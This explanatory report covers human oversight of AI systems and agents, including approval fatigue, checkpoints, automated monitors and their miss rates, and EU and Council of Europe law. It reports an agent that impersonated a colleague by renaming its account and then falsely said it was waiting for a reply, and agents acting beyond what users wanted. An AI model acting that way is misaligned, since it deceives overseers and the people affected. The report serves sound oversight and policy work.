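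Good results with the AI running are weak evidence of how well people can do without it. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a mathematical model of an organisation whose staff use an automated checker to help find errors. With a less informative checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a very informative one, it detects 99.3% and then only 21.5%, because the organisation no longer pays for routine practice. The percentages come from the model's assumptions rather than measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

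Gan and Gan describe US rules for nuclear reactor operators that combine practice with testing. A licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to remain active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and every licence holder takes an operating test each year. A waterworks could set its own minimum amount of hands-on dosing, test operators yearly, and require anyone who misses the minimum to work under supervision before resuming.

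Someone also has to record the practice. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots were doing so.

Retraining after a failed drill takes time, so staff need to be more capable than the required minimum. In an example from Gan and Gan, capability falls by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to help. Staff must then start about 37% above the required level (1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37) to avoid falling below it before the training takes effect. If the operators at the waterworks don't have that margin, the plant needs other protection in the meantime, such as tighter limits on the controller's doses or a qualified operator on loan from another plant.

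## Overseeing AI agents that take many actions

The benefits agency can work out how many reviewers it needs because each flag is a single output that takes about 12 minutes to check. That method doesn't work for AI agents, which carry out a task through many actions, such as searching records, running programs or sending messages, and choose most of them as they work. If the agency gave its flagged claims to an agent, the agent might open a claimant's file, compare bank records, write to an employer and put the payment on hold. A clause under which "a person reviews the system's output" doesn't specify which of these actions a person has to see.

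### Why clauses written for single outputs fit badly

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of the 98 actions it took in 22 minutes, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. Someone checking every action would have reviewed dozens of harmless ones to find those two, while someone checking only the result would have learned that the agent never got the code but not that an account now had the wrong name.

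Errors can also occur long before they become visible. In the 95 failed runs that the same paper analyses, the original error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An AI model did the analysis, which covered only failed runs, so the figures don't show how often agents go wrong. But they suggest that a person who sees only the last step may be approving the result of a much earlier mistake.

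Reading the full record of an agent's actions is rarely practical. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD) and partners in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents can outpace human monitoring. Their logs are long and often repetitive, so the important parts are hard to find.

The person overseeing an AI agent is often also its user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person who wants the task finished must also approve the agent's actions, judge whether they are safe and foresee their effects. A caseworker with a backlog has a reason to approve the agent's actions. They suggest that nobody should give an approval they benefit from. An agency can arrange this more easily than someone working alone.

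### What approving every step would take

The failed run gives a rough idea of the workload:

**98 actions ÷ 22 minutes × 60 ≈ 267 actions an hour**

If a person needs 30 seconds to check an action, they can approve 120 an hour, so one agent would need more than two reviewers working without a break. Ten agents would need about 22. If the agent had to wait for one reviewer to approve each action, the checks would add 49 minutes to a 22-minute run. Other agents may act more slowly, and this one spent most of its time waiting. But if a person had to approve only the two actions that changed something, they could spend five minutes on each and finish in ten minutes.

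Many companies have avoided the problem by keeping runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in use or on trial. Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams said they gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable.

The figure describes practice between July and October 2025, among respondents who came largely through the researchers' networks and events. It shows that short runs are workable, but not that the people who intervened caught the errors. The number of steps is also the wrong thing for a charter to limit, because an agent can make a payment in its second step.

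### Approval fatigue

When people have to approve one request after another, they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The best figures on this problem, known as approval fatigue, come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

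A high approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove carelessness, so Anthropic also ran a test with planted errors. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

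Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people rather than the same person over time. Even so, 13.6% is a very low catch rate for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

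Some users turn off approval requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent approve everything in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. These users may have switched from approving each step to watching the whole run, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users didn't intervene much more often.

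Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people who supervise agents not only get tired but, more seriously, gradually lose the skills they need to supervise them. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

Mitchell and her co-authors wrote a position paper with no new experiment, and much of their evidence on skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The colonoscopy studies measured skill directly, but their results conflicted. Mitchell and her co-authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. That is a good reason to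 think overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that skills will decline. The remedies they propose, including breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without the AI, are sensible even if the decline turns out to be small.

### How people check an agent's work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. A clause that requires only "review of outputs" would leave out most of this.

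The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it had passed its tests. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't show how many errors the developers missed. But these were experienced programmers checking code, and caseworkers supervising an agent that searches databases would probably find oversight harder.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was there to check. The full list of steps was too long to follow comfortably, but a summary could hide the step that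 went wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence suggests that asking overseers whether they like a display is an unreliable way to judge it.

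*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one scientist supervising a team of agents that ran X-ray experiments on tiny crystals, with a lead agent directing several specialists. The scientist made a distinctive contribution, catching 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialists' known errors in three sessions. Nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed, and the agents may have corrected some before the scientist had a chance to.

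The scientist often noticed results that made no physical sense. In one case, the agents were supposed to be able to take measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist looked at a map of the measurements, saw that they still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and asked why. An agent then found and corrected the fault in the code. This is one scientist at one instrument, but it is a good reason to show overseers a direct record of what happened as well as the agent's account. At the agency, overseers would see a list of payments now on hold, taken straight from the payment system.

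### Approval only for high-stakes or irreversible actions

Government guidance from 2026 mostly gives up on approving every step. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. It recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare
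- irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job
- actions that users choose for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

Other governments use similar wording. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard, the *Agentic AI addendum*, asks Australian government bodies to make it possible for people to intervene in "irreversible or high-risk actions". ASD recommends that several agents agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

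Selective approval saves people's attention for the decisions that need it, but someone has to sort the actions beforehand. Dayos, a software company whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, scored its IT support requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not touch the remaining 10%. Dayos gives no error rates, so the case shows how to sort actions but not how well the sorting works. The benefits agency could apply the same questions to its agent:

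| Agent's action | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | Low | Yes | No approval |
| Writing to an employer about a claimant | Serious | No | A caseworker approves |
| Putting a payment on hold | Serious | Only partly | A caseworker approves |
| Deleting records | Serious | Perhaps not | The agent has no access |

The agency should answer these questions from the claimant's point of view, which is why a held payment counts as only partly reversible. It also needs a rule for repeated actions, because ten document requests in a week could drive someone to abandon a valid claim even though a single request is harmless.

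### Limits set in advance

A limit restricts what the agent is able to do, so it works however fast the agent acts and doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. IMDA advises deployers to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, and to enforce this in the software rather than through instructions to the agent. The waterworks could let an agent read sensor records and draft maintenance orders without connecting it to the pumps.

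However, they stop only the harms that somebody foresaw. In another of IMDA's cases, the human resources director sets in advance a ceiling on the total a payroll agent can transfer each month. The ceiling would stop a runaway payment, but it alone wouldn't stop the agent from paying the right total to the wrong people, so the system also restricts which employee records the agent can use.

Tight limits are inconvenient, so people loosen them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. ASD recommends increasing an agent's independence gradually and reducing it after failures. A deployer that follows this advice should record who loosened each limit and what evidence they had, because success on many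 easy tasks is weak evidence that an agent can handle harder ones.

### Checkpoints

At a checkpoint, the agent stops so that a person can review a meaningful piece of work, such as a plan before the agent carries it out or a batch of changes before they take effect. ASD asks for human control points throughout an agent's work, including live monitoring and interruption, approval of decisions, and audits afterwards.

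There is some evidence that people engage more with plans than with single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its permission requests, so these users are clearly not approving plans by reflex. Part of the difference must come from plans giving people more to disagree with, and rejecting a plan isn't the same as catching a dangerous one.

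An agent may depart from the plan a person approved, yet some developers in Dhanorkar's study treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. A caseworker who approves "check the claimant's income" has not agreed to send the employer a letter, so the software should stop the agent again if it tries to send one.

IMDA also recommends keeping approval requests short and clear instead of showing long logs. This is reasonable for someone with many requests to handle, but a short summary can leave out the mistake, as in the browser studies. Each request could state the action and its risk in a sentence or two and link to the original records. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that the person give written reasons for either approving or rejecting.

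### Actions that people can undo

If staff can reverse an agent's actions, they can review them later and in bulk. ASD includes reversibility among its control points and recommends ways to return a system to a known good version. Dayos takes this approach with its simplest requests, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks.

Two weeks may be fine for a password reset but would be far too long for a stopped benefit.

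Restoring the agent also does not repair what it did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Some restored agents can also repeat a payment they have already made. The deployer therefore needs a list of every outside change the agent made and a tested way to reverse each one, including a letter of correction to anyone who received wrong information.

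### Automated monitors that alert a person

A monitor can check every action without fatigue. In Anthropic's test, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The check is an AI model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

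The check did somewhat worse on real cases. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 7% to 27%. When the check let an action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

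A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. Anthropic's full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, or about one an hour for an agent that takes 267 actions an hour. The check's quick first stage, used alone, missed fewer dangerous actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, or about 23 an hour. If a person had to review all of those, approval fatigue would soon return.

An alert also has to prompt an effective response. In 31% of the 95 failed runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. ASD wants agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. This is a useful backstop, but ASD also warns that language models often fail to recognise the limits of their knowledge, so the trigger should not depend only on the agent's own assessment of its uncertainty. The deployer can add fixed triggers, such as a second failed attempt to open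 a restricted file.

Someone must also be available to answer approval requests. IMDA recommends refusing by default when the human supervisor is unreachable or no approval rule covers the action. Under this default, the benefits agency's payments would continue overnight unless a caseworker had approved stopping them. Protective actions, such as the waterworks' automatic shut-off, would have to be exempt.

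## What EU law requires

EU law prescribes few of these arrangements in detail. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but most of its oversight duties don't apply until December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions made without human involvement since 2018. Both laws apply to the benefits agency. The waterworks can largely ignore the GDPR because its controller works with chlorine readings, not personal data.

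### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy of the text in force since July 2026, has five paragraphs, which mainly bind providers. The first requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. For example, a company could not sell the waterworks a sealed controller and leave the operators to work out how to stop it.

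Under the second paragraph, the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. The Act's definition of misuse includes the results of predictable human behaviour, which ought to cover rubber-stamping. If the fraud model's instructions require caseworkers to read the whole file, the provider can foresee that many won't when the queue is long.

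Article 14(3) requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This gives providers some leeway, but probably not much. Griesel and Matschak noted that the Commission's 2020 white paper also made oversight proportionate, but only for systems already classed as high-risk, which limited the scope for weak measures. The same reasoning applies to Article 14.

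The third paragraph also lets the provider build a measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The controller's provider could build in a switch that disconnects the controller from the pumps, or specify that a trained operator must always be on site. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions. This gives providers an incentive to write "the operator must check every output" instead of paying for a safer design.

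The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list, so a provider can argue that its system needs less than this.

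The ability to stop the system is much easier to check than awareness of automation bias. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a stop button works. Awareness may also not help much, since clinicians in the knee-scan experiment followed wrong advice despite a warning. The last ability on the list is stopping the system safely, and Article 14 does not require that anyone be able to set the chlorine dose by hand afterwards, so a charter that promises manual control goes beyond what the Act requires.

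The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking people out of a crowd by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it, and the system's logs must record who they were. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception can therefore remove the second check in fields where a false match can lead to someone's arrest or deportation.

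The two-person rule would not apply if the benefits agency asked claimants to prove their identity with a selfie. The Act treats that as verification, because the system only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

### What deployers must do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but the article does not protect overseers whose managers punish them for overriding the system.

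The Act doesn't define "necessary support". Suppose the agency has two reviewers for its 10,000 flags a month. Even if they are well trained and can cancel any flag, they have less than two minutes for each. A claim file takes about ten minutes to read, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that they lack support. But the agency could reply that Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its own staff and resources. A charter can avoid that argument by stating that support includes time.

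Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must immediately report any serious incident they identify. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to someone's health and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so a chlorine overdose or discriminatory flagging could qualify.

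Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. A public authority may not use such a system if it finds that the system has not been registered in the EU database as required. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for the agency, because a claimant who wins an appeal after eight months could find that the record of how the overseer handled the flag no longer exists.

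### What Article 14 leaves open

Providers must state how accurate their systems are, but no one has to report this for the people overseeing them. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or a minimum time they must spend on each case, and it sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification. The agency's caseworkers could have all five abilities without its provider knowing whether they catch 60% of wrong flags or 20%.

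There is a case for not setting a legal minimum for the share of AI errors that human overseers catch. That share varies so much between tasks that one minimum for insulin pumps, job applications and benefit claims would make little sense. But legislators could have required deployers to measure and justify their own rates.

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on AI liability, Bauer (2026) argues that the law requires overseers to have a capability, but regulators can observe only procedure, such as who has the job and what training they received. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has a commercial interest in the problem. The argument also goes too far, because planted errors can measure the capability, although the Act doesn't require anyone to plant them.

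*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that future compliance tests will range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a particular setting. Checklists take little staff time, and two inspectors will usually reach the same result. But the agency with two reviewers could pass one easily, because it has assigned the role, trained the staff and provided an override. An experiment could reveal that its reviewers miss most errors, but it would take far more staff time, and the result would apply only to that model and that work.

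### What the standards and the Spanish guide add

Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. Following them is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The standards are late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write them, adopted exceptional measures to have them available by the end of 2026, including a request that a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. Human oversight originally shared a draft standard with logging and transparency, and AESIA still described it that way in December 2025. It now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment until October 2026, leaving very little time to meet the target. Even a quality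 management standard whose formal vote closed in June 2026 still appears as "not harmonized" in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

DIN's edition of the oversight draft would usefully add to Article 14 in places. One clause covers testing for automation bias, where the Act requires only awareness of it, and another covers overload and conflict. The draft also covers limits on the residual risk where oversight depends on the deployer's measures, which could discourage providers from leaving design problems to the operator. For biometric identification, it addresses how to keep reviewers independent of each other, which matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

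However, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so an agency that buys its fraud-detection model will find less in it about its own role. The AI Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these guidelines could help deployers more.

In the meantime, Spain's guide is one of the more practical explanations of Article 14. AESIA developed the non-binding guide through the country's regulatory sandbox, in which companies and authorities try out the rules together. It explains the article using two invented systems, one that grants public aid and one that controls an insulin pump. In the pump example, a failed device misreads the patient's blood, the AI proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it because no doctor has checked it. The waterworks could have the same problem with a faulty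 chlorine sensor.

AESIA's measures include a suitable interface, clear roles, a self-assessment questionnaire and planted errors. The planted errors are the most valuable addition because they let an agency measure whether overseers "remain aware", although AESIA treats them mainly as a way to raise awareness. Punzi and colleagues took a similar approach to recruitment systems, working with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for developers. The developers' answers can reveal a missing safeguard, but not how often a recruiter will catch a bad ranking.

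### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR applies whether or not a system uses AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it.

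In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, the law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards. The benefits agency would probably need such a law, since claimants have no ordinary contract with it and can hardly refuse consent freely when they need the money.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person at the end. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA explained its scoring in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor, claiming it was a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made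 the decision.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank, which hadn't calculated it, could not. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object before it protects them.

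The ruling matters to the agency because it focuses on how much the score determines the decision rather than on who signs it. If a high score almost always stops a payment, a caseworker's signature may make little legal difference. The parallel isn't exact, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas the agency holds both the score and the claim file and could explain both. But if the agency bought scores from an outside company that calculated them on its own account, the two cases would be very similar.

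The agency can stay outside Article 22 if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

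The EDPS recommends that deployers presume a process is automated, and arrange oversight accordingly, when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law, but it is a sensible default for a charter. The agency would then have to show that its review is real, for instance with records of which documents caseworkers opened and how many planted errors they caught.

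### The right to an explanation

Article 22 stops applying once a person has a meaningful part in the decision, but the right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86* still applies. It covers a decision that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

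Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For fully automated decisions, the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a complex formula alone is not enough. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already has an equivalent right. That argument is strong for fully automated decisions. It is weaker when a caseworker has read a claimant's file, because the claimant may need Article 86 to find out that a model had flagged it.

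*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. A married claimant who is told "The model flagged your claim because another claimant uses the same bank account, and the caseworker did not contact you" could reply that the other claimant is their spouse, but "The system identified a risk" would give them nothing specific to dispute. Article 86 of the AI Act does not itself entitle anyone to a new decision, so a charter still has to promise reconsideration.

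### Dates, amendments and fines

The Digital Omnibus on AI changed the timetable much more than the oversight rules. Legislators signed it on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The wording of Articles 14 and 86 stayed the same. The main dates are now:

- **25 May 2018:** Article 22 of the GDPR began to apply.
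- **2 August 2026:** Article 86 of the AI Act began to apply, at least on paper.
- **2 December 2027:** Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems in Annex III.
- **2 August 2028:** Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk AI under the product safety laws in Annex I.

The Omnibus postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the main duties that follow, but Article 86, which is in a different chapter, kept its original date. The agency could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. A claimant could answer that Annex III already lists the system and that legislators chose not to postpone the right to an explanation. The text doesn't settle the matter, but a charter could promise explanations now.

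Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a further grace period under Article 111(2) of the Act for systems already on the market or in use before the new duties apply. These systems stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The agency could therefore start using its fraud model in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years without following Article 14.

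The Omnibus did not amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that a contract can justify such a decision even if a person could have made it. Anyone copying Article 22 into a charter should check whether the proposed wording has become law.

A provider whose system doesn't meet Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. These fines don't cover breaches of Article 86, and the penalty for ignoring a claimant's request depends on national rules.

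Under both the AI Act and the GDPR, each country decides how far it can fine its own public authorities, so a benefits agency might face no fine at all. The GDPR's maximum fine for breaching Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of turnover, which is higher than the AI Act's.

People who suffer harm may also be able to sue. Bauer points out that the Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, but that EU countries must adopt new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. These rules cover software and make it easier to prove a defect in technically complex cases. They apply to injury and damage to property or data, but not to purely financial loss, so a resident made ill by an overdose of chlorine might have a claim against the controller's provider, while someone who lost a benefit payment would not.

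### What this means for the agency and the waterworks

| Rule | Benefits agency's fraud model | Waterworks' dosing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | Apply from December 2027, or by August 2030 if the model is already in use | Apply from December 2027 only if the Act classes the controller as high-risk, with the same grace period for older systems |
| Two-person check | Does not apply | Does not apply |
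| Article 22 of the GDPR | Applies now if no person is meaningfully involved | Does not apply |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | Applies, though the start date is open to dispute | Does not apply, because the article excludes critical infrastructure |

The agency's most urgent legal problem comes from the GDPR. If the agency stops a payment as soon as the model flags a claim, and a caseworker reviews the flag within three days, nobody has taken part in the decision to stop the payment, however careful the later review is. A hold of a few hours may not affect the claimant significantly, but three days without rent money could. The agency needs either a law that authorises the automatic hold with proper safeguards or a caseworker who reads the file before the payment stops.

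For the waterworks, what EU law requires depends almost entirely on whether the controller is a "safety component". The Omnibus clarified that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health or to property. Disinfecting drinking water fits that description well, though the provider could dispute it. The definition also covers components whose failure endangers health. The European Commission's draft examples include a water-pressure sensor but no dosing controller, so the question remains open.

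Even if the controller is high-risk, residents get no right to an explanation under Article 86. They must rely on the duties of the provider and the waterworks, and on separate drinking water laws. A charter could, for example, require a public report after every serious dosing error on what the overseer saw and how long the response took, which would be more useful to residents than an individual explanation.

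## What binding rules outside the EU require

Binding rules outside the EU are piecemeal. Most concern decisions about people, so they matter more to the benefits agency than to the waterworks. Several let a person challenge a decision but don't require anyone to watch the system while it runs. The most ambitious attempt at a common international rule initially included a right to human review, but the final version dropped it.

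### How a treaty lost its oversight duty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened a convention on AI for signature. A convention is a treaty, so it binds only the states that ratify it, which must then have laws or other measures to carry it out. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, follows the duty through the drafts:

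- **December 2020:** A preparatory committee listed sufficient human control and oversight among the principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee.
- **December 2021:** The committee proposed a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that AI makes or informs.
- **June 2022:** The first draft included a right to human review. It also gave people the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human.
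- **July 2023:** The right to human review had gone, but the option of dealing with a human remained.
- **December 2023:** That option had gone too. A draft article merely recognised the importance of human review, and even those words were in brackets.
- **Early 2024:** Negotiators deleted the words in brackets.

The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit right to human review in March 2024. In April its Parliamentary Assembly unanimously but unsuccessfully urged ministers to restore one. The negotiators met in private, and the official record contains no explanation for the deletions. Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed binding language on human involvement, and critics who thought the drafters gave way to win signatures from outside Europe. This is plausible, since the US, Canada, Japan and Israel all signed, but there are no public minutes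 to confirm it.

Article 15 of the final text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects, but it doesn't mention human review. Article 8 requires "oversight", mainly in the wider sense of audits, regulators and review boards, so a yearly inspection of the benefits agency could plausibly satisfy it.

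Human oversight appears only in the commentary. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) advises that when AI makes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights, the guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should respond to its operator and have built-in limits that it cannot override. Its overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

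Charter drafters could usefully borrow that passage, but states don't have to follow it. "Should" makes it a recommendation, and "for instance" makes it one option among several. The commentary's drafters also stated that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Amoroso concludes that a court could use it to clarify Article 15's vague wording, but not to create a duty.

The convention would still give a claimant some protection. Under Article 14, states must take measures so that people have enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially informed, and can complain to a competent authority. But each state decides what "substantially informed" means, and a state that sets a high threshold could exclude a model that only flags claims for a caseworker.

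### Whether human rights law implies the duty anyway

Amoroso argues that states may owe the duty even though the convention doesn't mention it. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to adopt rules that reduce foreseeable risks to people's rights (a "positive obligation"). Courts have traditionally applied this obligation to hazards such as dangerous industries and pollution, but an AI system that can wrongly deprive someone of a right is also a foreseeable risk. People make mistakes too, but they understand what a decision means, so they can catch errors that an AI system cannot recognise. Amoroso considers this judgement irreplaceable at present and concludes that human rights law requires oversight because technical safeguards alone would not be enough.

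The first half of the argument is persuasive. If a state must regulate a chemical plant that could poison its neighbours, it is hard to see why the state could ignore a model that could wrongly stop thousands of benefit payments. But Amoroso cites no judgment that applies the doctrine to AI, and a duty to reduce a risk usually leaves the state some choice about how.

The claim that nothing can replace human judgement is much weaker. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. At the waterworks, an interlock can prevent a chlorine leak that no operator could stop in time. A government could therefore argue that better testing, automatic checks and a right of appeal protect claimants more than a caseworker who approves every flag. Amoroso accepts that time pressure and fear of punishment can lead overseers to rubber-stamp decisions, which makes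 it harder to treat an overseer's mere presence as indispensable.

Amoroso also relies on Article 16 of the convention, but it requires only measures that "seek to ensure" that harm to human rights is "adequately addressed". The commentary adds that states are best placed to choose their own regulatory methods, and that the convention's general approach is not to create new human rights obligations. The convention therefore adds little to Amoroso's argument. It doesn't defeat the argument either, since Amoroso looks for the duty in existing human rights law, and Article 21 leaves existing rights intact.

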